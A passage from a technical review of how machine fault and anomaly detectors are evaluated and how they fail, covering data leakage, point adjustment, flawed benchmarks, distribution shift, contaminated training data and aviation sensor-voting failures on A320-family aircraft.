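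The crudest form of data leakage comes from dividing overlapping windows at random between training and test, which makes many test windows near-copies of training windows. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that this error went unnoticed in an earlier version of the work until an audit. The revised version holds out a whole operating condition for testing. This removes the near-copies, but if a dataset contains the same bearing at several loads, that bearing still appears in both the training and test data.

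*Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) raised this objection to the test accepted at the time, which trained a network at one motor load and tested it at another. In *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hendriks, 2021), six network set-ups averaged between 85% and 95% accuracy on that test. When Hendriks instead divided the data by fault size, so that the training and test data came from different damaged bearings, the same set-ups averaged between 36% and 53%. Guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

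Part of that drop occurred because the new split also changed the faults. A network trained on small pits had to recognise larger ones, which can produce quite different signals. For outer-ring faults at one end of the motor, the kurtosis (a measure of how spiky a signal is, about 3 for ordinary noise) was between 30 and 34 at all three loads, but 11, 3 and 37 across the three fault sizes.

In a cleaner experiment, Vieira and colleagues trained a network once and changed only the test set, so weaker training could not explain a lower score. The table gives the AUROC for a network that takes raw vibration as input.

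| Data | Bearings new to the network | Training bearings in another condition | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| University of Ottawa | 87% | 90% | 99.9% |

In the Ottawa data, the other condition was a more severe stage of the same fault. The Case Western test was hard because each network trained on only three recordings, one per fault type. With more training bearings and careful tuning, the best method reached 85%.

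That best method was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, using features that engineers had chosen. The best deep network reached 75%. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best, and Vieira and colleagues show why with invented data. They gave each of 48 imaginary bearings three weak signs of a fault and one strong, unique signature. No classifier that relied only on the fault signs could exceed 90.3% accuracy. When the test included bearings from the training set, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, scored above that limit because it had memorised the signatures. A small decision tree scored lower on this test but did better than logistic regression on new bearings once the training set included at least four bearings.

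Deep networks still score highest in some leak-free tests. On the Ottawa data, the deep network reached 93% and the random forest 86%. The number of different bearings in the training data affected results in every dataset, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same.

Using different bearings for training and testing suits a plant that replaces a bearing after each fault, because the next fault will be in a bearing the detector wasn't trained on. If a bearing was recorded both before and after it failed, its recordings can safely appear in both sets, because the bearing's identity doesn't reveal the label. Plants often don't know which bearing produced which recording. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest dividing the data by sensor or, better, by machine.

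The most recent work is more careful. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2026), Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik scored eight kinds of model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The best model scored 1.000 when only the load was new, 0.512 when the fault size was new, and 0.355 on Paderborn bearings that were not in the training data. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) still uses the Case Western data but states that its test covers new operating conditions, not new bearings.

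### When one flagged moment counts as a whole fault

Detectors that monitor a signal continuously raise a different scoring problem, because a fault lasts for a period and the detector may flag only part of that period. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, a rule that counts every moment of a fault period as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that one alert is enough for an operator to look into the event and find the rest.

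Point adjustment can greatly inflate the number of faulty steps credited to a detector that guesses at random. Suppose a detector ignores its measurements and flags 5% of steps at random. Its chance of missing every step of a 100-step fault period is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so it flags at least one step with probability 0.994. In a recording of 10,000 steps with ten such periods, it flags on average 50 of the 1,000 faulty steps and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones. Point adjustment counts every step of a fault period as detected if any step in it is flagged, which raises the 50 to about 994.

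| Detector, on 10,000 steps of which 1,000 are faulty | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of steps at random, ten fault periods | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Finds seven of ten fault periods, flags 60% of each, no false alarms | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Flags 0.5% of steps at random, one long fault period | 0.01 | 0.97 |

After adjustment, the random detector in the first row scores almost the same as the detector in the second row, even though the second would be useful in a plant and the first would raise an alarm every 20 steps in a healthy machine. The last row shows that long fault periods make the problem worse, because a few random flags are then enough for a high score.

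Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on five public datasets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. With point adjustment, random anomaly scores reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.97 and beat seven published methods on four of the datasets. Without it, the random scores had an F1 between 0.08 and 0.23.

Kim, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that credits the whole period only if the detector flags at least K% of it. At K = 20, the random detector from the first row would almost never get credit for a 100-step period. Other researchers give credit only if an alarm comes within the first few steps. With a limit of ten steps, the random detector's chance of credit falls from 99.4% to 40%.

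A stricter rule can also underrate good detectors. An operator could act on the single alarm that the tank's parity relation raises when a sensor bias appears, but a rule that requires alarms during 20% of the fault period would count the fault as missed. For safety, it would make more sense to count each fault once, as caught in time or not, and to report false alarms separately.

### The measures that replaced point adjustment

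Several newer measures avoid the adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on detectors with no skill. Using 250 recordings, Lyu counted how often a random detector reached 90% of the score of the best of six real ones. On a single run, it did so on at most 11% of the recordings under any of the new measures.

The result changed when Lyu kept the best score from several runs of the random detectors, as researchers do when they retrain a network from different starting points and publish the best result.

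| Measure | Single run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to a fault | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| F1 with at least 50% of the period flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

AUROC is vulnerable to chance because each recording contains a single short anomaly. A random score may rank that anomaly high or low, so its AUROC varies widely around 0.5, and the best of many runs can look like real detection ability. The area under the precision-recall curve for a random score stays near the share of anomalous samples, typically 0.34% in these data. Lyu therefore recommends precision-recall measures and asks researchers to report a single run or disclose how many they made.

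Vieira and colleagues recommend AUROC for bearings for the opposite reason, that it doesn't depend on how common faults are in the test set. That proportion is usually arbitrary in laboratory data. Both recommendations are reasonable. AUROC helps to compare detectors across datasets with different proportions of faults, but it is a poor guide to how many alarms would be real in a plant.

Researchers have not settled on a single measure for evaluating detectors. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that two popular scores, point adjustment and the Numenta benchmark score, could reward random predictions. In November 2026, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation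 Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* proposed another measure.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or wrongly labelled

A sound measure doesn't help much if the data are poor. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined the datasets that most anomaly detection papers used, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a university group, and found four kinds of flaw.

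Many of the benchmark problems are trivial. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 recordings with one line of code that compares each change in the signal with a limit. This shows that a high score on these data does not require a sophisticated method, although the line of code is not a usable detector because they searched for the best settings for each recording separately, using the known labels. In about half of the NASA recordings, the anomaly is many orders of magnitude larger than the normal signal.

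Anomalies are also far too common in some recordings. In a few from NASA, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a dataset in which one anomaly accounts for about 65% of all the anomalous steps. With point adjustment, a detector that flagged one moment of that anomaly and nothing else would get an F1 of 0.79.

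Some labels are wrong. In one recording from a Mars rover, a signal freezes three times in much the same way, but only one freeze is labelled an anomaly, so a detector that found all three would be scored as raising two false alarms. In Numenta's record of New York taxi demand, Wu and Keogh counted at least seven unlabelled events that deserved a label as much as the five labelled ones.

The fourth flaw is that anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, so a program that always flags the last point scores well. The 2024 survey partly defends this placement because a real machine usually runs normally first and fails later, but a detector in service doesn't know when the recording will end.

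Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each recording contains exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to locate it. They had asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so some of the anomalies are artificial. One example is a recording of a limping walker's strong foot that includes a single step by the weak foot. *PaAno* (2026) lists the one-anomaly rule among the unrealistic assumptions of older benchmarks and instead uses the newer TSB-AD collection, which corrects faulty labels. *PaAno* also drops point adjustment. It cites *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz and colleagues, 2024), among others, for the warning that point adjustment and tuned thresholds can inflate scores.

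In 2020, Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning detects anomalies better than much simpler methods. Deep networks have improved since, but the 2026 finding that pretrained models did no better than two one-line baselines suggests that the complaint still applies.

### Faults made for the test

A pit cut by sparks has a regular shape and a fixed size from the moment the machine starts. Damage in service usually starts small and spreads, and it may come with worn surfaces or dirty lubricant that also change the vibration. Simulated faults are even more regular. The tank's leak removes exactly 0.1 per step from a known moment, whereas a real leak might grow for months, and the maintenance record would give only the date somebody noticed it.

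Researchers can also accidentally create differences between healthy and faulty recordings. To damage a bearing, they have to remove and remount it, which may change the vibration. Rosa and colleagues mention that the healthy Case Western recordings they needed existed only at 48,000 samples per second, so they converted them to 12,000 to match the faulty ones. If the conversion leaves any trace, a network could use it to separate healthy from faulty bearings perfectly, and nobody could tell from the score.

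It is harder to say how much artificial damage inflates results. Knap and colleagues trained models on Paderborn bearings with artificial damage and tested them on bearings worn out in lifetime tests. The best macro-F1 was 0.637, which is poor for three classes. But the models had also never seen the test bearings, which lowers scores by itself. They did worse, at 0.355, when training included real damage and the test used four new bearings, although that task had four classes. Separating the two effects would take many bearings with each kind of damage. Hendriks argues that the standard test should eventually be to train on artificial faults and test on natural ones, or to train on laboratory data and test on field data.

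### Accuracy when faults are rare

Laboratory datasets contain mostly faulty machines because researchers want to study faults, whereas most machines in a plant are healthy. The usual selection of Case Western data has 18 faulty configurations (three fault types, three sizes and two positions) and one healthy one. If each contributed the same number of samples, a program that labelled every sample faulty would be right about 95% of the time.

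A balanced test set prevents this trick but still doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in service, as with the electric-car batteries. On the Ottawa data, the network of Vieira and colleagues caught 90% of inner-ring faults but wrongly flagged 6.5% of the other samples. That rate is far too high where faults are rare.

A false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate is more useful to an engineer than a single average. The random forest reached an AUROC of 85% on the Case Western data. To catch 90% of the faults, however, it wrongly flagged between 27% and 42% of the other samples, depending on the fault type, which is too many for a plant alarm.

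### A checklist for reading a score

- Which bearings, machines or plants in the test were absent from training? New windows or a new load are weak evidence.
- Does the score use point adjustment? If so, look for the result without it.
- On which data did the developers choose the threshold and the other settings?
- How many runs did they make, and is the score the average or the best?
- What would a trivial detector score on the same test, such as random flags, a constant "faulty" or an untrained network?
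- Did the faults develop in service, or did somebody cut or simulate them?
- How many false alarms a day would the detector raise at the plant's own fault rate, and how late would the true alarms come?

Most of these questions also apply to model-based detectors. An engineer who tunes a physics-based detector on the test scenarios gets an inflated score, just as a network's developers do. Suppose the engineer tests the tank's detector on 1,000 healthy checks and sets the threshold just above the largest residual. The report will correctly list zero false alarms for those checks. But if the noise values are independent, a new residual has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest of 1,000 earlier ones. At one check a second, the detector would raise three or four false alarms an hour.

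Simulated faults can inflate a physics-based detector's score even more than a learned one's, because the simulator often uses much the same equations as the detector, as in the wind turbine competition. But physics-based detectors are less prone to memorising individual bearings, since the formula for a bearing's impact frequency contains only its geometry and speed, not its other peculiarities. Networks can gain some of this advantage from their inputs. When Vieira and colleagues replaced raw vibration with the spectrum of its envelope, where those impact frequencies show up, the network's AUROC on the unseen Paderborn bearings rose from 54% to 77%. However, engineers usually calibrate the coefficients of a physical model on a particular machine. If they then test the detector on that same machine, the score doesn't show how well it would work on another machine of the same type.

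## How do learned detectors fail?

Even a properly measured test score applies only to conditions like those of the test. Once a detector is running in a plant, a healthy machine's readings can change because an operator raises the load or a technician fits a new sensor. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a detector receives in use differ from the data used to fit it.

### New loads, repairs and replaced sensors

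A repair alone can trigger a false alarm. Suppose the tank's old level sensor had always read 0.2 too low. The PCA detector would then have learned y = 5u − 0.2 from the recordings as the healthy relation. After a technician fitted an accurate sensor, the readings would lie on average four standard deviations from that relation, and the detector would report a fault. *Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) lists maintenance among the causes of shift in recordings of machine sounds.

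Load has a larger effect on many machines. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, measured this effect on an electric motor with one broken rotor bar, a conductor in the rotating part. They trained an autoencoder on healthy recordings from the single kind of sensor that worked best, first at all five loads and then at only the two lowest. They also trained a network that reconstructs each kind of sensor signal from the others, such as the vibration from the current. The table gives the AUROC.

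| Load | Autoencoder, trained at all loads | Autoencoder, trained at 0% and 25% | Cross-sensor network, trained at 0% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than guessing, because it means that at full load the healthy motor got a higher anomaly score than the faulty one about three times out of four. The cross-sensor network did better, presumably because the relation between two signals changes less with load than either signal does. But it was clearly better only when the shift was large. When the training data lacked only the 25% and 75% loads, its overall AUROC was 0.88, against 0.87 for the autoencoder. The figures for loads in the training data are probably too high, because the training and test windows came from the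 same continuous recordings.

Detectors trained on sound recordings can show a similar drop. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which entrants get 990 healthy clips of a machine in one condition and only ten in another. The organisers' baseline autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.71 for fans in the first condition and 0.39 in the second. For slide rails it fell from 0.70 to 0.49, but for valves it rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. The 2026 competition adds a second microphone, placed further from the machine, to help entrants separate factory noise from the machine's own sound (*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, 2026).

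Some failures come from using a single alarm threshold across operating conditions. A detector can separate healthy from faulty samples well in every condition and still need a different threshold in each. On a small brushless motor, Jensen and colleagues' network had an AUROC of at least 0.86 at each of 14 speeds, but only 0.68 when they pooled the speeds, because healthy scores at some speeds were higher than faulty scores at others.

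To address this, they keep a running average and spread of healthy scores for each operating condition and set the threshold from those. The F1 score was then 0.90 on the brushless motor, and 0.94 on the motor with the broken bar when the three highest loads were missing from training. The published precision, recall and accuracy for the broken-bar case imply that the detector still flagged about 6% of healthy windows, each a tenth of a second long, so an operator would need further filtering. The method also requires a known list of operating conditions and assumes that a machine healthy before a change of condition is still healthy just after it.

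Moving to another machine is usually a bigger shift. The bearing model of Zou and colleagues named the fault correctly less than half the time on nine of ten unseen datasets, even though its training was meant to prevent this by penalising internal features that revealed the speed, load or bearing type. Labelled examples from the new machine helped far more.

### Updating can teach a detector to accept a fault

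If a machine keeps changing, an engineer can let the detector keep learning, but the detector may then learn to treat a fault as normal. One common technique takes each new batch of data and recalculates the averages that a network uses to scale its internal values. If the batch comes from a faulty machine, the fault becomes part of the new baseline.

Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, tested this on recordings from a large test facility for mixed flows of air and water. Compared with no updating, the updating technique lowered the detector's F1 from 0.62 to 0.36 for an air leak but raised it from 0.11 to 0.51 for a fault that diverted the flow. An operator would not know in advance which effect to expect.

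Sun and Fink's remedy separates control variables, such as the inflow of air and water, from sensor readings. They freeze the main network and add a small one that receives only the control variables and predicts a correction for the new operating conditions. A fault that appears only in the sensor readings therefore can't influence the correction. F1 rose to 0.76 for the air leak and 0.69 for the diverted flow. At a second facility, F1 for a blocked air line rose from 0.43 to 0.70, but the AUROC stayed at 0.61, so the improvement came from a better alarm threshold, not better separation. The method also assumes that control variables change for harmless reasons. This is often false with feedback control. For example, the leaking tank's pump input rises because of the leak.

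Slow faults are harder to keep out of an adaptive baseline. Suppose the tank's detector compares each parity residual with a running average and moves that average 1% of the way towards each new value. A leak that grows by 0.0001 per step shifts the residual by 0.1 after 1,000 steps and by 0.3 after 3,000. The running average follows with a lag of 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, well below the residual's noise of 0.067. At this rate, the leak can grow to any size without causing an alarm.

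Jensen and colleagues update their running average only when the new score is below a second, usually stricter, limit. This keeps a sudden fault out of the average, but the tank's slow leak would still affect it, because no single value is far from the recent ones. The broken-bar recordings contain damage of a fixed size, so the results don't show how well the threshold works for a growing fault.

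A person can check the updates instead. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a detector that extends its model of normal behaviour only with data that an operator has labelled normal. Keeping the original average and comparing the updated one with it also helps. In the tank, the two would differ by about 0.1 after 1,000 steps. The gap would not show whether limescale or a leak caused the drift, but somebody would know to investigate.

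### Faults without a label

A classifier has to pick one of its known labels even for a new fault, and it can be extremely confident in its choice. Suppose a classifier for the tank uses the parity residual r, averaged over several steps so that its noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. Its labels are "healthy", with an average of 0, and "leak", with an average of −0.1. If the two are equally common, the best classifier uses

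ln(p_leak / p_healthy) = −111 × (r + 0.05)

At r = −0.1, this gives a 99.6% probability of a leak. Now suppose the pump's valve sticks open and adds 0.3 of water per step, so r = 0.3, ten standard deviations from the healthy average. The formula still gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of "healthy", because r is even further from the leak average. The probabilities compare the two labels and don't measure whether either one fits.

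A classifier can also be wrongly confident when a new fault resembles a known one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to overlap between classes in the network's internal features. The researchers make small changes to the network's parameters and treat a sample as less certain if the predictions vary. Their work is on classifiers in general, not machinery.

Learned industrial detectors have failed on unknown events after doing very well on known ones. Developers had reported detection rates above 99% for learned detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) tested such detectors on types of attack left out of their training data and found that they generalised too poorly to detect those attacks.

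The usual remedy is to let the classifier output "unknown", an approach called open-set diagnosis. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) trains on healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults, then tests under changed operating conditions with combined faults added as unknowns. The method rejects a sample as unknown if it lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest class, or if its distance to the nearest class is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest.

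Both rules would reject the stuck valve in the tank example, but the second would also reject about 30% of ordinary leaks, because noise often moves a leak's residual too far towards the healthy average or away from both averages. The value of 0.3 was tuned on bearing data and would need changing for the tank. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) therefore reports both the share of unknown faults accepted as known states and the share of known states rejected as unknown. The first kind of error can lead to a wrong decision, while the second gives operators more work.

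Engineers can also put a detector trained only on healthy data in front of the classifier, since such a detector doesn't need a label for each fault. Jensen and colleagues set their adaptive threshold for one broken rotor bar, then used it unchanged on motors with three or four broken bars or damaged bearings. It flagged every faulty window, and at least 93% of its alarms were correct even when the higher loads were missing from training. Those faults were easier to detect than the single broken bar, so the result is weak evidence that the method would catch subtle new faults.

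Once someone has identified the new fault, the classifier needs a label for it. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a study of ultrasonic metal welding, adds an output for each new fault and retrains only the last layers, so a few samples are enough to update the model. The paper notes that so few samples can cause difficulty, particularly when several new faults appear together.

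### Faults that the network reproduces

An autoencoder detects a fault only if it reproduces the faulty signal badly. Training doesn't ensure this, because it lowers the error on healthy samples without constraining the error on anything else.

PCA shows the problem most simply. SPE was zero when the tank ran at the unrecorded set point of 15, and it would also be zero if a software error had raised the pump input and overfilled the tank to that level. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this holds for any PCA detector. A sample that lies entirely along the retained directions can be written as a = Pc, for some list of numbers c. The columns of P are at right angles and have length 1, so PᵀP is the identity matrix, and the reconstruction is

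PPᵀa = P(PᵀP)c = Pc = a

The error is zero however large c is, even when the sample is far from the healthy data. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same directions, so it misses the same faults.

Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction was nearly perfect, in places with lower error than for much of the healthy data. Networks with smoother units had less trouble far from the data but could still reproduce samples between two healthy clusters.

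They found similar failures in a larger network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. By searching the network's middle layer, they produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a real digit was 8.47.

These images were found by a deliberate search, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real fault would go unnoticed. Whether a network had such a region also depended on the digits used and the random starting point, and sometimes a region disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. The healthy data alone don't reveal which networks are affected. The problem does not seem confined to artificial images, since an autoencoder mostly reproduced faulty signals better than healthy ones for the motor at full load.

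Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for abnormal samples that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it. Adding the T² statistic catches the overfilled tank. The equivalent check in a network's middle layer is less dependable, because a clearly abnormal sample can be close to healthy ones there. Other researchers have added a memory of typical healthy patterns to the network, but according to Bouman and Heskes this severely reduces its ability to reproduce healthy data.

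A low error also doesn't guarantee that the readings make physical sense. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that learned detectors for water-plant data do not enforce the physical relations among the signals, which is one reason to add physical constraints.

### Faults in the healthy data

Engineers usually label a recording healthy because nobody reported a fault, so it can include faults that nobody noticed. If the tank had a leak of 0.1 throughout the recording, PCA would learn y = 5u − 1 as the healthy relation. It would then treat the leak as normal and raise an alarm after the repair, because the repaired tank would be 20 standard deviations from that relation.

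More often, only part of the data is affected. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) found anomalies in the training portions of 122 of the 259 Yahoo recordings it used.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how attack samples in the training data affect detectors on the water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal operation, then trained them again after adding samples recorded during simulated attacks, equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data. They also added noise to some of the normal samples, which changed little. The table shows results for nine of the detectors.

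| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local density) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based outlier detection | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
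| Histograms of single signals | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The three detectors that compare a sample with its neighbours became useless, scoring no better than a program that flagged every sample (about 0.22). The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, lost half its score when the added samples amounted to 1%. A neighbour-based detector is vulnerable because it stores individual samples. If one or a few come from a fault, the next sample from that fault has close neighbours and looks normal. PCA summarises all the samples in a few directions, and 1% of them can't change those directions much.

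The test may exaggerate the damage to neighbour-based detectors, because the added samples and many of the test samples came from the same attacks, sometimes seconds apart. *COMET* (2026) describes a detector that also stores patterns from the training data, but averages the distance to several neighbours. It remained robust on four of five datasets when its developers placed artificial anomalies of four kinds in 5%, 10% and 25% of the training steps. They explain that the anomalies had little effect on the stored patterns because they were sparse and varied. Faults that recur in the same form, such as a valve sticking every few weeks, are therefore probably more harmful in the training data than an equal number of unrelated glitches.

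Ozbek and colleagues also kept the data for choosing the threshold free of faults. In a plant, an unnoticed fault could be in those data too, and would raise the threshold.

The safest remedy is to find the faults in the training data and remove them. In *Serial-OE* (2025), a study of machine sounds, every method did worse as the share of anomalous sound in the normal training data grew. But picking out about 80 seconds of anomalous sound and using it as labelled examples could improve detection by nearly 5%. Where nobody can check the recordings, Ozbek and colleagues' results favour PCA or a one-class support vector machine, which scored 0.07 lower in F1 than the best detector on clean data.

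### Alarms that point to the wrong sensor

After an alarm, an operator needs to know where to look. Many learned detectors can rank signals by how far they depart from their predicted values, but the top-ranked signal often doesn't come from the faulty component. For example, when feedback masks the tank's leak, a crew that follows the ranking would inspect a healthy pump.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested such rankings on 156 cases where the altered sensor or actuator signal was known. Of these, 67 came from two real water testbeds and 89 from simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. The percentages refer to the cases that each detector caught.

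| Detector | Altered signal ranked first | Altered signal in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast of each signal separately | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, which compares each signal with its own past | 18% | 47% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 30% | 72% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |

Earlier work had reported much better results, tracing eight out of ten attacks correctly, but it covered only a fraction of the attacks in one dataset.

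The timing of the alarm explains much of the error. In one case, the prediction error for an altered chemical sensor signal was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had reacted and many other signals had changed. Very early alarms also cause problems because the network's 50-step input window still contains mostly normal data. The rankings were usually best when the alarm came between 50 and 100 steps after the change, but few alarms did. For the convolutional network, only ten of the 103 detected cases fell in that range.

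General-purpose tools for explaining neural networks did no better at the moment of the alarm. They improved when Fung and colleagues gave them a window that started exactly when the signal was altered. With the convolutional network, one tool, LEMNA, then ranked the altered signal in the top 11% on average, compared with 25% before. Operators can't use this method because nobody in a plant knows the starting time, but it shows what better timing could achieve. On/off valves were especially hard to identify, even with the ideal window.

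A weighted average of several rankings did better than any single ranking, and did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. That delay is acceptable for an operator looking for a cause, but too long for a system that has to choose a backup immediately.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate how useful such rankings would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of two signals that omitted the right one 70% of the time scored 1.3, and a list of 20 that omitted it 10% of the time scored 3.1. Seven people are too few to determine the best list length. Some already complained that false alarms sent them on long searches for nonexistent faults.

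## How have physics-based and knowledge-based detectors failed in service?

Airliners, helicopters and refineries relied on voting, limits and simple counts to detect faults long before neural networks were used to monitor them, and accident investigators have documented some of these detectors' failures in detail. In several cases the detector worked as designed but missed the fault because its designers had expected a different one. Accident reports don't show how often the same detectors prevented an accident.

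### Frozen sensors on an A320

The angle of attack is the angle at which an aircraft meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. An Airbus A320 has three vanes that measure this angle, and its flight control computers use the readings to prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T took off from Perpignan to check the systems of a leased A320 before its return to Air New Zealand. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. According to the BEA findings reproduced in Albright (2016), workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors, and water got inside two of them and froze.

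The sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were close to each other and normal for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate the stall protection, although Airbus specifies about 14,000 feet for this check. The protection never activated, because the computers were still using the cruise angle. The frozen angle also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' display wrong, because they became a fixed fraction of the current speed. If that fraction was 80%, the display would show a limit of 160 knots at 200 knots and 80 knots at 100 knots, so the aircraft could never slow to the limit. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, at about the right angle, which indicates that sensor 3 was working. The crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

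One check did react to the frozen sensors. An A320 computer estimates the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculates it from the take-off weight and the fuel burnt. The two results disagreed, which triggered a message to check the weight. This form of analytical redundancy worked even though two of the three sensors had failed together. But the message was only about weight, and the crew did not notice it.

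Voting relies on two sensors almost never failing at the same time. Rinsing the aircraft with the sensors uncovered made a simultaneous failure far more likely, because the same water could reach all of them.

### The vote that rejected the working sensor

Six years later, two sensors froze on an A321, a longer version of the A320, as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes the voting logic, in which the computers compare each sensor's value with the average of all three and reject the unit whose value is too far from it. As long as units 1 and 2 pass this check, the computers use only those two.

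The table shows what this logic does when the true angle is 1.5 degrees and a frozen sensor reads 4.5. The values are illustrative.

| Situation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average | Furthest from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 frozen | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Sensor 1, by 2.0 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 frozen | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Sensor 3, by 2.0 |

When two of three sensors freeze at the same value, the working sensor is twice as far from the average as either frozen one, so it crosses the threshold first.

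On the A321, the same kind of sensor fault caused a false stall alarm instead of a missed stall, because the frozen value was too high instead of too low. The angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and at Mach 0.675 it was 4.2 degrees. The computers calculated an angle 0.3 degrees above that. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to a stall. It descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute while the co-pilot pulled the stick back, and the crew levelled off about 4,000 feet lower.

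About a minute after the nose dropped, the computers rejected the unit connected to sensor 3, and a maintenance message also listed sensor 3. The crew switched that unit off, which changed nothing, and switched it back on. Technicians on the ground then looked at the values the aircraft had sent and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 were frozen. Nearly an hour after the nose dropped, the crew switched off unit 2, which shut down the protection, and the aircraft handled normally again.

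In December 2014, Airbus told crews to disable the protection by switching off two of the three units if this happened. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, made the procedure mandatory the next day and issued a similar order for the larger A330 and A340. Airbus called the procedure provisional and said it was working on a permanent solution. Until then, pilots had to recognise the fault themselves when the computers misdiagnosed it.

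Frozen readings are fairly easy to find in recorded data. Airlines searched past flights for sensors with unnaturally constant values and gave the BFU their analyses, although the BFU did not know in detail how each airline had searched.

### False spikes on Qantas flight 72

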